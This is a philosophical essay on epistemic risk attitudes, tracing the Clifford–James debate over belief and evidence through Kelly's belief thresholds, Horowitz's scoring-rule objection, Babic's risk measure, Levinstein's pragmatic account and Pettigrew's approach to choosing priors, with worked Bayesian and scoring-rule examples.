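# Epistemic Risk Attitudes and Whether Temperament May Shape Rational Priors

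## James, Clifford and the question of temperament

An epistemic risk attitude is a person's willingness to risk being inaccurate for the chance of being very accurate, regardless of the practical results. Some people would rather hold no opinion than a false one, while others accept many false opinions to gain a few true ones. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference can make different opinions rational for different people or is a bias that a careful thinker would notice and correct. The modern debate goes back to the English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford, who in the 1870s condemned all belief that goes beyond the evidence, and the American psychologist and philosopher William James, who answered him in 1896.

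Two jurors can hear the same witnesses, look at the same exhibits and come away with different opinions about the defendant's guilt. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* recounts the philosopher Gideon Rosen's 2001 view that neither juror need be irrational. Suppose that both have the same information, that neither has misheard or miscounted, and that they differ only in temperament, a lasting disposition such as boldness, caution, hopefulness or fearfulness. One juror hates to be wrong and the other hates to miss the truth. Either this difference is enough to make both opinions rational, or at least one of the opinions is irrational.

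### Credences, priors and Bayes's rule

A juror may believe that the defendant is guilty, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. These are attitudes of full belief, which has no degrees. The juror will also be more or less confident of the defendant's guilt. Philosophers call a degree of confidence a credence, measured from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of a claim has a credence of 0.8 in it. Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the laws of probability, so a rational juror with a credence of 0.8 in guilt has a credence of 0.2 in innocence.

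Bayesians also have a rule for learning. In the vocabulary of Skillful Reasoning's *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, a prior is a credence just before some piece of evidence comes in, and a posterior is the credence just after. Bayes's rule takes a person from one to the other. Say that the police find a partial fingerprint at the scene which matches the defendant's, and that such a match has a chance of 0.9 if he is guilty and 0.3 if he is innocent. Then:

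P(guilty, given the match) = (0.9 × prior in guilt) ÷ (0.9 × prior in guilt + 0.3 × prior in innocence)

A juror who starts with a prior of 0.5 that the defendant is guilty ends up at 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 0.75. A juror who starts at 0.2 ends up at 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.43. Both have updated correctly on the fingerprint, yet one now thinks the defendant is probably guilty and the other thinks he is probably innocent. If the prosecution had two more pieces of evidence of the same strength, each independent of the rest, the two jurors would reach about 0.96 and 0.87, so a difference in priors matters most when there is little evidence. Bayes's rule does not determine which prior a juror should start with, and temperament might play a role there.

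Permissivism is the view that one body of evidence can allow several rational responses. Uniqueness is the view that each body of evidence allows exactly one. Greco and Hedden, in *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology*, describe the dispute as being about how much slack the requirements of rationality leave. Titelbaum and Kopec point out that philosophers use these labels for different views. Roger White, who argued for uniqueness in 2005, meant that the total evidence fixes one rational attitude to any proposition. Richard Feldman, whom White said he was following, also meant that the evidence justifies at most one of a set of competing theories. A single case in which rationality allows two responses would be enough for permissivism, so a defender of uniqueness has to rule out every such case.

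### Clifford's rule

Clifford begins *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) with a shipowner about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. He knows that she was not very well built and has often needed repairs, and others have raised doubts that she is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that she has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions of the builders, until he sincerely believes she is safe. She sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

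Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths, however sincere he was, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". He then changes the story so that the ship makes this voyage safely and many more after it. The owner is just as guilty, Clifford says, and "would only have been not found out", because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief. In a second story, agitators publicly accuse a religious minority of stealing children, when a fair inquiry would easily have shown them the charge was baseless. They too are sincere, and Clifford condemns them in the same terms whether or not the accused later turn out to be guilty.

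One objection is that the wrong lies in the owner's action, since he could have felt sure of his ship and still had her examined. Clifford grants that people have a duty to check before acting, but he holds that the belief is still wrong. Someone who already holds a strong belief, or wishes to hold it, cannot investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. Every belief also shapes later conduct and makes the mind readier to accept others like it. Clifford therefore extends the verdict to everyone, even the villager talking in the alehouse. A person who believes carelessly becomes credulous and encourages carelessness in others, much as a thief does harm by making himself dishonest even when the victim never misses the money. He concludes with the sentence he is best remembered for: "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

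Clifford's considered position may be milder than that sentence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief*, because he later explains what he counts as sufficient evidence. He lets people rely on a witness when they have reasonable grounds to think the witness honest and informed, and go beyond their own experience by assuming that what they do not know is like what they do know. He also says it is often a duty to "act upon probabilities" where the evidence does not yet justify belief, since acting is how one gets more evidence, so a follower of Clifford can be cautious about belief without being timid in action.

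Clifford defends the rule entirely on moral grounds, arguing that careless belief is wrong because it harms other people. The universal form of the rule depends on his claim that no belief is ever without effect on mankind, which is hard to accept for, say, a private opinion about who wrote an anonymous poem. Where a belief harms nobody, Clifford gives little reason to prefer avoiding error to finding truth.

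### James's reply

James delivered his answer, *The Will to Believe*, as a lecture to a college audience, and described it as a defence of the right to adopt religious belief when logic alone has not compelled it. He first concedes that nobody can decide to believe that two one-dollar bills make a hundred dollars. He also shows little warmth for Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible winnings are infinite and the stake is small. A faith adopted after such a calculation would, he says, lack the soul of real faith.

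James's thesis applies only to what he calls genuine options, which are live, forced and momentous. An option is a choice between two hypotheses. A hypothesis is live for a person if it strikes that person as a real possibility, and an option is live when both of its hypotheses are. An option is forced when there is no third course. "Either call my theory true or call it false" is not forced, since the listener can decline to judge, but "either accept this truth or go without it" is, because declining to judge means going without it. An option is momentous when the chance is unique, the stake is large and the decision is irreversible. James's example is an invitation to join Nansen's expedition to the North Pole.

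James holds that "our passional nature" not only may but must decide a genuine option that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". He argues that leaving the question open is also a decision, with the same risk of losing the truth. Jackman (1999), in *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe*, observes that readers often take "passional nature" to mean desire, when James means everything that upbringing and circumstance leave in a person, including fears and prejudices. Jackman also separates two claims that the lecture does not clearly distinguish. The first is that the passions inevitably influence such decisions, which the conditions on a genuine option support. The second is that this influence is legitimate.

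James defends temperament's role in belief largely by distinguishing two commands for inquirers, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!", which people usually treat as one. They differ because a person who escapes one falsehood may fall into another or end up believing nothing at all. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could do so perfectly by suspending judgment on everything, while someone who cared only about truth could believe every claim and miss none of the true ones. Real thinkers balance the two aims, and evidence alone does not seem to determine how. Evidence may show that a claim is 70% likely without settling whether that is likely enough to believe it. Philosophers have since tried to formalize James's idea for credences and priors as well as full beliefs.

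James then applies the point to Clifford, arguing that anyone who says it is better to go without belief forever than to believe a lie is expressing a feeling, a "preponderant private horror of becoming a dupe". James admits to some of the same horror but thinks that worse things can happen to a man, and he compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to keep out of battle forever rather than risk one wound. In his view, the cautious thinker is also moved by passion but has mistaken it for pure intellect.

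James's argument is effective against anyone who assumes that caution is the neutral setting. It is less fair to Clifford, who justified his caution by the harm that credulity does to other people, a reason James ignores when he speaks of "private horror". The argument also has a gap. One can agree that truth and error both matter, and that weighing them involves a value judgment, and still hold that there is one correct way to weigh them. James's case against this rests mostly on the lack of a proof. He asks for proof that being duped through hope is much worse than being duped through fear and, finding none, claims the right to choose his own form of risk. Permissivism would follow if no single weighing were correct, but not if one were correct and the proof were merely hard to find.

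A second weakness is that a forced option may force a person to act without forcing belief. Bertrand Russell imagined coming to a fork in the road without knowing which branch leads to his destination. He must take one, but he can treat it as a working hypothesis without believing it is the right one. Jackman, who discusses the example, replies on James's behalf that belief and working hypothesis differ only in how much commitment a person's behaviour shows. The traveller can turn back, whereas a climber who leaps a chasm because he will otherwise freeze has committed himself as fully as anyone can. The reply works if belief is simply willingness to act irrevocably, which is close to James's own definition, but it is much weaker once credences are considered. A climber who gives himself a 0.4 chance of clearing the gap, and no chance of surviving the night on the ledge, has every reason to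 jump and need not raise his credence above 0.4.

James wanted less boldness in science than his polemic might suggest. He argues that facts about nature don't depend on what anyone thinks, that there is seldom any hurry to settle them, and that having a theory of Röntgen rays (X-rays) makes no difference to most people. So the options are not forced, and he calls "sceptical balance" the wise attitude for anyone judging a scientific claim. For making discoveries, however, he thinks the indifferent investigator is useless, and that the best one combines an eager interest in one side of the question with an equal nervousness about being deceived. His permission to lean towards hope therefore doesn't apply to most of science or, he adds, to most human affairs.

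James extends his thesis to cases in which belief helps to bring about its own truth. Someone who trusts that a new acquaintance likes him often comes to be liked. A few highwaymen can rob a whole train because each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone else stands up. If the passengers all trusted each other to rise, nobody would attempt the robbery. The point is good, but it lends little support to the general thesis, because the two jurors disagree about something that happened before either of them entered the courtroom, and their beliefs cannot change it.

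James cares most about religion, which he thinks meets every condition he sets. A person who waits for more evidence avoids error if religion is false, but if it is true he loses the good of it as surely as if he had denied it. James likens him to a man who puts off proposing to a woman until he is certain she will turn out to be an angel. He ends by pleading for tolerance, arguing that neither believer nor sceptic should issue vetoes to the other.

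### Temperament as a hidden premise

James's 1896 lecture is about a right to believe in special circumstances. In *Pragmatism* (1907), based on lectures he gave ten years later, he made a broader claim about how philosophers arrive at their theories. He said the history of philosophy is largely "a certain clash of human temperaments". A philosopher's temperament "loads the evidence for him one way or the other", and gives him a stronger bias than any of his stated premises. Since nobody accepts temperament as a reason, the philosopher offers only impersonal arguments and doesn't mention his strongest premise. James sorted philosophers into the "tender-minded", who go by principles and tend to be optimistic and religious, and the "tough-minded", who go by facts and tend to be pessimistic and sceptical. He admitted that the types were somewhat arbitrary and that most people are a mixture.

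This is a psychological claim, and James offers it from observation, with Plato, Locke, Hegel and Spencer as his examples of strongly marked temperaments. Even if it is true, it does not show that temperament should influence how anyone weighs the evidence. James himself says that a philosopher cannot claim superior discernment merely because of his temperament. He went further in an earlier essay, "The Sentiment of Rationality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James*, he held there that when two conceptions satisfy logic equally well, the one that better awakens our active impulses will prevail, and "deservedly" so. That is a claim about what people ought to accept, but it applies only to such ties.

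### Three attitudes that are easy to confuse

"Cautious" and "bold" can describe at least three things, and Clifford and James both shift between them. The first is an epistemic risk attitude, which is an attitude to being wrong. The second is a practical risk attitude, which is how much weight someone gives to the worst outcomes when choosing what to do. The third is a wish that something be true.

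Clifford's example of the shipowner can be extended to distinguish epistemic risk attitudes from practical caution and wishful thinking. A surveyor with no money in the ship and no friends aboard, asked only for her opinion, shows an epistemic risk attitude if she keeps her credence in the ship's soundness near the middle because she would hate to be confidently wrong either way. A passenger who is 95% sure that the ship is sound may still refuse to board because drowning would be so terrible. He is very cautious in practice, but his credence need not be cautious. The owner engages in wishful thinking when he talks himself into believing that the ship is sound because he wants to avoid expensive repairs.

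Changing the details of a case helps to distinguish practical caution, wishful thinking and attitudes to epistemic risk. If the cautious passenger is given a lifeboat, he may board, though his credence that the ship is sound has not changed. If the owner learns that the insurers will pay double for an unsound ship, he will probably start to suspect the builders again. Neither change should affect the surveyor, whose attitude to epistemic risk favours neither answer. By this test Clifford's best-known example is a poor guide to epistemic boldness, since the owner's fault was to stifle his doubts in favour of the answer he wanted. A person could be quite ready to risk error and form a confident view on modest evidence, and still listen to every doubt.

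James's religious argument draws on attitudes to truth and error, practical stakes, and wishes. His two commands are to know the truth and to avoid error. The "vital good" that a believer stands to gain is a practical stake, of the kind he had been unenthusiastic about in Pascal's wager. He also expresses a wish when he speaks of yielding "to our hope that it may be true". His own life shows how closely the three can be connected. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James*, in the spring of 1870 he was close to invalidism and had considered suicide, in despair at the thought that everything he did was predetermined. After reading the French philosopher Charles Renouvier, he resolved to believe in his own freedom, without objective evidence for it, and began to recover. His recovery is a reason to be glad he made that resolution, but it has no bearing on whether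 he was free.

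## Weighing truth against error in beliefs and in credences

James held that a person's passions settle the balance between "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!", but he never worked out how a given balance leads to a given belief. Later philosophers did so with simple arithmetic. Babic's *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* cites a 1962 article by Isaac Levi on the seriousness of mistakes in full belief. Pettigrew's *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2021) combines an argument by Thomas Kelly with a method that Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst developed independently, following a suggestion of Carl Hempel's. The argument works well for full belief but is much harder to make work for credences, and priors are credences.

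### Thresholds for belief

Suppose that a person gains R for getting a claim right, which means believing it when it is true or disbelieving it when it is false. She loses W for getting it wrong, and suspending judgment counts as 0. These amounts measure only how much she cares about accuracy, so someone who mainly wants truth has a large R and someone who mainly dreads error has a large W. If the evidence gives the claim a probability of r, the expected values of her three options are:

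Believing: r × R − (1 − r) × W

Disbelieving: (1 − r) × R − r × W

Suspending judgment: 0

Believing is better than suspending judgment when r is greater than W/(R + W), and disbelieving is better when r is less than R/(R + W). If W is greater than R, the threshold for belief is above one half and the threshold for disbelief is equally far below it, and the agent should suspend judgment when r is between them.

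Suppose the evidence makes it 0.2 probable that a minor poet wrote an anonymous poem, and nothing practical depends on the answer. Ruth and Peter both value being right at 1 and suspending judgment at 0. Ruth counts being wrong as a loss of 2, so she believes a claim when its probability is above 2/3 and disbelieves it below 1/3. Disbelief here has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she disbelieves that the poet wrote the poem. Peter counts being wrong as a loss of 9, which moves his thresholds to 0.9 and 0.1. His expected value for disbelief is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so he suspends judgment. Yet both accept that the probability is 0.2, and if they were equally careful with money they would take the same bets on the authorship.

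Boldness has a limit in this model. Once R is at least as large as W, suspending judgment is never better than both believing and disbelieving, and a person should go with whichever of the claim and its denial is more probable. Even someone who didn't mind error at all would disbelieve a claim with a probability of 0.2, because disbelieving a falsehood also counts as being right. The model therefore has no counterpart to James's imagined thinker, who believes everything so as to miss no truth. At a probability of exactly 0.5, a person whose R equals her W may believe both a claim and its denial, which Pettigrew takes as some reason to think that rationality forbids setting R equal to W.

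Kelly's conclusion is a form of permissivism, since Ruth and Peter have the same evidence but should rationally have different attitudes. This can happen even when the evidence isn't vague or messy. In Pettigrew's example, you are about to draw a ball at random from an urn that you know holds seven purple balls and three green ones. Everyone should agree that the probability of purple is 0.7, but people whose threshold for belief is below 0.7 should believe that they will draw a purple ball, and those with a higher threshold should suspend judgment. How far people may differ depends on which values of R and W are rational. One might allow R = 2 and W = 3, which puts the threshold at 0.6, but reject R = 1 and W = 1,000, which puts it above 0.999.

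Like James, Kelly assumes that several ways of weighing truth against error are rational. If only one ratio of W to R is correct, only exact ties leave room for choice. Thresholds also have a well-known drawback. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, so even the cautious Peter should believe of each ticket that it will lose, while knowing that one will win. Those who think rational beliefs must be consistent with one another will therefore reject thresholds.

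A defender of uniqueness about credences can accept everything Kelly shows, because Kelly's model starts from a probability that the evidence has already fixed. Ruth and Peter differ over how high or low a probability must be for belief or disbelief, whereas the jurors in the previous section differed over how probable the defendant's guilt was. To make temperament relevant to the jurors' disagreement, one has to show that it can affect the probability itself.

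### Horowitz's objection

Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, reports that Kelly once found James's point about weighing truth against error plausible only for full beliefs, but later came to think that, so far as it works at all, it works equally well for credences. Horowitz adapts one of Kelly's examples into a case called Election, in which two people have the same evidence about a coming presidential election and agree that it favours the Democrat. One cares more about believing truth and has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, while the other cares more about avoiding error and has a credence of 0.6. Kelly suggests that each can regard the other as reasonable, given the other's goals.

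Horowitz compares this with two people in a diner that serves only French fries and ice cream. One prefers salty snacks and the other sweet ones, so they should order different things. Each can see why the other's order is right and could recommend a dish to the other that they wouldn't choose themselves. Election would be the same kind of case if attitudes to truth and error worked like tastes in food, but Horowitz argues that it isn't.

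Her argument uses epistemic utility theory, which treats having a credence as if it were a choice judged only by its accuracy. A scoring rule, a formula for how far a credence is from the truth, measures that accuracy. The best-known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier described in 1950 as a way to judge weather forecasts. It sets the penalty for a credence of x at (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. An obvious alternative is the linear or absolute-value score, with penalties of 1 − x and x respectively. Both scores give lower penalties to credences closer to the truth.

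Let the evidence support a probability of 0.7 that the Democrat will win. The expected penalty for a credence of x under the Brier score is

0.7 × (1 − x)² + 0.3 × x² = (x − 0.7)² + 0.21

which is lowest when x is 0.7. Under the linear score it is

0.7 × (1 − x) + 0.3 × x = 0.7 − 0.4x

which keeps falling as x rises, all the way to 1.

| Credence | Expected Brier penalty | Expected linear penalty |
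|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

So a person who measured accuracy by the linear score would do best to become certain of a Democratic victory if her evidence made it 70% likely, and certain of a defeat if her evidence made victory 30% likely.

The Brier score is strictly proper and the linear score is not. A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone who holds a credence of p, whatever p may be, expects every other credence to be less accurate than p. Writing s1 for the penalty when the claim is true and s0 for the penalty when it is false, the condition is that for every p and every other credence x:

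p × s1(p) + (1 − p) × s0(p) < p × s1(x) + (1 − p) × s0(x)

There are infinitely many such rules, and they reflect quite different attitudes to error. The log score, for example, sets the penalty at the negative of the natural logarithm of the credence one gave to what turned out to be the case. Under the Brier score, a credence of 0.99 in a falsehood gets about four times the penalty of a credence of 0.5. Under the log score it gets nearly seven times the penalty, and the ratio grows without limit as the credence approaches 1. It seems natural for someone with a horror of being duped to choose the log score and for a more relaxed person to choose the Brier score, but when the evidence supports a proposition to degree 0.7, a credence of 0.7 has the lowest expected penalty under both scores, as it must under any strictly proper rule. Both people in Election should therefore have the same credence,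 however much they differ over truth and error.

Raising a credence slightly from 0.7 lowers the penalty a little if the claim is true and increases it a little if the claim is false. If 0.7 is the best credence when the evidence supports 0.7, the expected gain and expected loss must be equal, so the gain if the claim is true has to be exactly three sevenths of the loss if it is false. Per unit of credence, the gain and loss are 0.6 and 1.4 under the Brier score and about 1.43 and 3.33 under the log score, which give the same ratio. Anyone who gave the gain more weight than this because she cared more about truth would no longer be using a strictly proper rule. She can still choose how much accuracy matters in one part of the scale compared with another, for instance near 0.99 compared with near 0.5.

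Horowitz makes the same point about learning. Every strictly proper rule favours updating by Bayes's rule, so a person's posterior depends only on her prior and her evidence. The two people in Election have the same evidence, so if they end at 0.7 and 0.6, they must have started with different priors. Perhaps one thinks that a candidate who leads in the polls will probably still lead in six months, while the other thinks that a lot can happen in that time. Each can then explain the other's posterior by an earlier opinion, but not by what the other values.

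Horowitz doubts the possible reply that a prior is itself an expression of value, because expecting trends to last seems to be an opinion about what the world is like. If priors are simply early credences, the argument also becomes less interesting, since it assumes that several priors are rational in order to infer that several posteriors are. Her reply leaves open whether only one prior is rational, but it shows that James's two commands have so far given no reason to think that several are.

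Another way to rescue the argument is to let people adjust their credences after updating. In Election, both might agree that the evidence supports 0.65, and then one might raise her credence to 0.7 while the other lowers his to 0.6. Horowitz objects that this goes beyond the evidence. James might have been happy with that, but the more moderate idea behind the argument was that values help determine what the evidence supports. It is also odd for each of them to hold one credence while admitting that the evidence supports another.

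### Why only strictly proper rules are allowed

Horowitz's objection depends on excluding scoring rules like the linear score. If some of these rules were legitimate, attitudes to truth and error would change credences, as Kelly hoped. Philosophers have offered several reasons for excluding them, some better than others.

One argument against improper scoring rules is that a person who uses one has to disown her own opinion. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who uses the linear score expects a credence of 1 to be more accurate, so she seems to have no reason to stay at 0.7. Horowitz borrows David Lewis's example of *Consumer Reports* rating consumer magazines and naming a rival as the best. If the two magazines recommend different toasters, a reader who trusts *Consumer Reports* gets inconsistent advice about which to buy.

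She could raise her credence to 1, but then she would have trouble learning. Horowitz cites Frank Arntzenius's observation that a user of the linear score who leans at all to one side should guess immediately and stick with it, even if she knows that more evidence will arrive within the hour. Eric Swanson considered letting her wait until all the evidence is in and then maximize accuracy once. That would let her learn sensibly, but her scoring rule would not influence her opinions in the meantime. Otherwise she would need two sets of credences, one for learning and one for accuracy.

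The linear score also gives absurd results when a person has several credences. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour a credence of 1/3 gets a total linear penalty of 4/3, whichever ball is drawn. Someone who gives each colour a credence of 0 is incoherent, since one of the colours must be drawn, but gets a total penalty of only 1. The linear score therefore rates the incoherent person as more accurate whatever the outcome.

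Graham Oddie and James Joyce argued that every legitimate scoring rule must be strictly proper. Almost everyone agrees that if you learn only that a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, your credence in heads should be 0.7. Suppose that under some scoring rule a person with that credence expected 0.8 to be at least as accurate. She could then move to 0.8 without new evidence and without expecting to be less accurate, even though her credence should still be 0.7. The same reasoning applies to every other probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Alan Hájek objected that people also have credences about the chances themselves, and it isn't obvious that claims of that kind have chances. Pettigrew, who wrote the entry, suggests that the objection might extend to claims of ethics or mathematics. The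 objection limits the argument's scope but doesn't affect ordinary empirical claims, such as who will win an election.

Deriving strict propriety from the idea of accuracy itself would be more satisfying. Some attempts define the penalty by the distance between a person's credences and the truth, but their results depend on the measure of distance, and adding up the plain differences gives the linear score again. Robert Williams and Pettigrew instead consider a person who must give the same credence to each of three claims, of which two are true. They propose that her most accurate choice should be 2/3, which it is under the Brier score, whereas under the linear score it is 1. Together with some technical assumptions, this test admits all the continuous strictly proper rules and no others. A supporter of the linear score could still reject the test, and Levinstein finds strict propriety hard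 to justify by reflection on accuracy alone.

The first reason is the strongest because it requires no theory of distance, only that a person be able to stand by her own credence.

Attitudes to error still matter when the best credence is unavailable. In a case that Horowitz takes from Sarah Moss, an evil scientist is about to change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets you choose which. Under the Brier score the two are equally bad, but the log score favors 0.6 because it penalizes confident errors heavily. Horowitz regards this as a dilemma in which neither option is fully rational. Her opponents could treat it as an ordinary choice of the lesser evil, but little would follow about elections or juries, where the best credence is still available.

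### Babic's measure of epistemic risk

Babic accepts that a person should have the credence she expects to be most accurate, and therefore that attitudes to risk play no direct part in choosing it. In his view, they determine how risky each credence is, meaning how much its accuracy depends on how things turn out.

Babic begins with the credence that carries no risk. Under the Brier score, a person with a credence of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 whether the claim is true or false, so she knows her penalty in advance. A person with a credence of 0.8 gets 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Babic calls the credence at which the two penalties are equal the risk-free credence, p*, defined by s1(p*) = s0(p*).

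The risk of any other credence is the area between the two penalty curves from p* to that credence:

Risk(p) = ∫ |s1(t) − s0(t)| dt, taken between p* and p

Under the Brier score, the gap between the curves at t is |2t − 1|, so a credence of 0.8 has a risk of 0.09 and a credence of 0.9 has a risk of 0.16. Credences of 0.2 and 0.1 have the same risks as 0.8 and 0.9, respectively, because the Brier score treats the two directions of error alike.

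Babic's main theorem connects this area with a familiar quantity. Entropy, in the general sense he uses, is the penalty that a person expects for her own credence, p × s1(p) + (1 − p) × s0(p). Under the log score it is Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, and under the Brier score it is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a credence of 0.8. Adding the risk of 0.09 gives 0.25, and for a credence of 0.9 the sum is 0.16 + 0.09, again 0.25. For every strictly proper rule that meets some mild conditions,

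risk + entropy = constant

where the constant is the greatest entropy that any credence has under the rule. The proof turns on the balance described above. Because small gains and losses cancel out at a person's own credence, the slope of the entropy curve at p is exactly s1(p) − s0(p). As she moves away from p*, entropy therefore falls by the same amount as the area between the curves grows.

Babic's example of an unequal attitude to error is a rule that Joyce had discussed:

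s1(p) = (1 − p)³ if the claim is true

s0(p) = (3p² − 2p³)/2 if the claim is false

If the evidence supports a credence of p, the expected penalty for a credence of x is p(1 − x)³ + (1 − p)(3x² − 2x³)/2. Its slope with respect to x simplifies to 3(1 − x)(x − p), which is negative when x is below p and positive when x is between p and 1. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only at p, so the scoring rule is strictly proper.

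The penalties are equal when 3p² − 6p + 2 = 0, which gives p* = 1 − 1/√3, or about 0.42. At p*, the penalty is about 0.19 whether the proposition is true or false. The entropy is p(1 − p)(2 − p)/2, although Babic's text leaves out the division by 2. Raising the credence from p* by 0.2 creates a risk of about 0.031, and lowering it by 0.2 creates a risk of about 0.039, so lowering it is riskier. A person with this rule should take 0.8 from the evil scientist, while a user of the log score should take 0.6.

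Babic offers the rule for someone who is more afraid of missing a truth than of accepting a falsehood. A scientist may be pursuing an important hypothesis that she might never revisit if she wrongly rejected it, whereas she could easily correct the mistake later if she wrongly accepted it. A weather forecaster may worry more about overlooking a tornado than about predicting one that never comes. The rule gives a penalty of 1 for being certain that there is no tornado when there is one, but only 0.5 for being certain of a tornado when there is none.

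Yet the least risky credence is 0.42. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.125 if there is a tornado and 0.25 if there is not, the reverse of the order at the extremes, and the two are equal only when the credence falls to 0.42. So a forecaster who dreads missing a tornado, and who wants to take as little epistemic risk as possible before she has any evidence, would start by thinking a tornado less likely than not. Babic gives 0.42 as the starting point for such a person, which is surprising given his description of her. Knowing which mistake someone fears more is therefore not enough to tell whether her least risky credence is above or below 0.5.

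His theorem also implies that, under the tornado rule, being certain that there is a tornado and being certain that there is none are equally risky, although one mistake is penalized twice as heavily as the other. A person who is certain either way expects no penalty, so both certainties have zero entropy and hence the same risk. Babic's measure adds up a person's movement away from the safe point, which is only part of what people ordinarily mean by risk.

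None of this directly answers Horowitz's argument. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.7, someone who uses the tornado rule and someone who uses the Brier score should both have that credence. They disagree only about how much risk it involves. Babic thinks that attitudes to risk can do more before there is any evidence, when someone needs a prior and has no earlier credence from which to calculate expected accuracy. Pettigrew also focuses on the choice of a prior, but he puts attitudes to risk in the decision rule instead of the scoring rule.

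### Scoring rules for someone who must act

The forecaster minds one error more than the other because tornadoes kill people, which is a practical reason. Babic considers this a strength of his account, since he sees no reason why practical concerns should not shape how someone values accuracy. But an epistemic risk attitude was supposed to be independent of practical results. Levinstein goes further and treats accuracy as valuable only because it leads to better decisions.

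He starts with Alice, who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, she loses 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it, she loses 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 0.4. Any two credences on the same side of 0.4 lead her to do the same thing, so for this decision a credence of 0.5 is as good as 0.9. In general, the threshold for acting is the extra loss from acting needlessly, divided by the sum of that loss and the extra loss from failing to act when one should. The threshold for belief, W/(R + W), has the same form, which may be why James's two commands suit belief so well. In both cases, how bad the two mistakes are determines the threshold with which a person compares her credence.

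Alice doesn't know in advance which decisions will depend on her credence, so she can judge it by the loss she should expect over all of them. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that the result is a proper scoring rule, and Levinstein applies his theorem to accuracy. Let m(q) be the weight of decisions with a threshold of q, which combines how likely Alice is to face them and how much is at stake. Then:

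s1(x) = ∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, from x to 1

s0(x) = ∫ q m(q) dq, from 0 to x

The rule is strictly proper if Alice gives some weight to nearly every threshold. Equal weight everywhere produces the Brier score. Extra weight near 0 and 1 produces the log score, which roughly suits someone insuring a house, for whom the difference between a 0.01 and a 0.0001 chance of fire matters a lot. This is a new reason for using strictly proper rules that doesn't rely on any intuition about pure accuracy. It assumes that Alice maximizes expected utility and that her credence has no effect on the outcome, which excludes cases like James's train passengers.

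For the tornado rule, the formulas give a weight of 3(1 − q), so decisions with low thresholds count most. In these decisions, a small probability is enough reason to act because failing to act would be much worse than acting needlessly. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed tornado has a loss of 9, the threshold is 0.1. The forecaster should sound the siren when her credence is 0.15, and she doesn't need to pretend that it is higher. The rule requires her to be careful at the low end of the scale, since confusing 0.05 with 0.15 could lead to deaths, while confusing 0.85 with 0.95 would rarely change what she does.

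The weights also explain the puzzling 0.42. Three quarters of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.5, so a forecaster with a credence of 0.5 acts in most of the decisions that matter to her. If there is no tornado, she has taken many needless precautions, and if there is one, she has missed few necessary ones. She needs a lower credence to make her losses the same either way. She already acts at lower thresholds because she fears missing a tornado, and that fear gives her no further reason to raise her credence.

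On Levinstein's account, then, the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face and their stakes, not on her temperament. A timid forecaster and a bold one who expect the same decisions and stakes should use the same rule, and one person may need different rules for forecasting rain and house fires. Someone who believes in purely epistemic value can reject this account, but she then has to explain what else would make one strictly proper rule right for her and another wrong.

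The choice of scoring rule affects what evidence people should seek. In Levinstein's example, Alice has a credence of 0.5 that her team won tonight. She can look up who was pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or try a source that has a 20% chance of giving her the result and otherwise gives her nothing. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.1875 for looking up the pitcher and 0.2 for trying the other source, so she should look up the pitcher. Under the log score, the penalties are about 0.56 and 0.55, so she should try the other source. Horowitz likewise suggests that James's goals may belong to inquiry, where people choose whether and how to gather evidence. Two people who start with the same credence and care differently about accuracy may then end up with different credences, but only because they sought different evidence.

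## Choosing a prior by one's attitude to epistemic risk

Horowitz's objection to Kelly starts from a credence that the evidence already supports, and every strictly proper scoring rule recommends that same credence. Someone with no evidence has no such starting point, so she can't calculate which credence has the highest expected accuracy. Expected accuracy is an average weighted by probabilities, and she has none yet. Pettigrew thinks attitudes to epistemic risk matter at this stage. In his theory, people choose a prior by a rule that uses no probabilities, and because several such rules are rational, several priors are too.

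In *Taking risks and picking priors* (2020), a post on the M-Phi blog, Pettigrew borrows David Lewis's figure of the "superbaby", who has no evidence but already understands every proposition. No real person is like that, since people acquire concepts and evidence together. But an adult who knows a lot about other things may have no evidence on a new question, and a scientist who has to supply priors for a statistical model may hold opinions she isn't supposed to use. A juror is in much the same position when the judge tells her to forget everything she has heard about the defendant.

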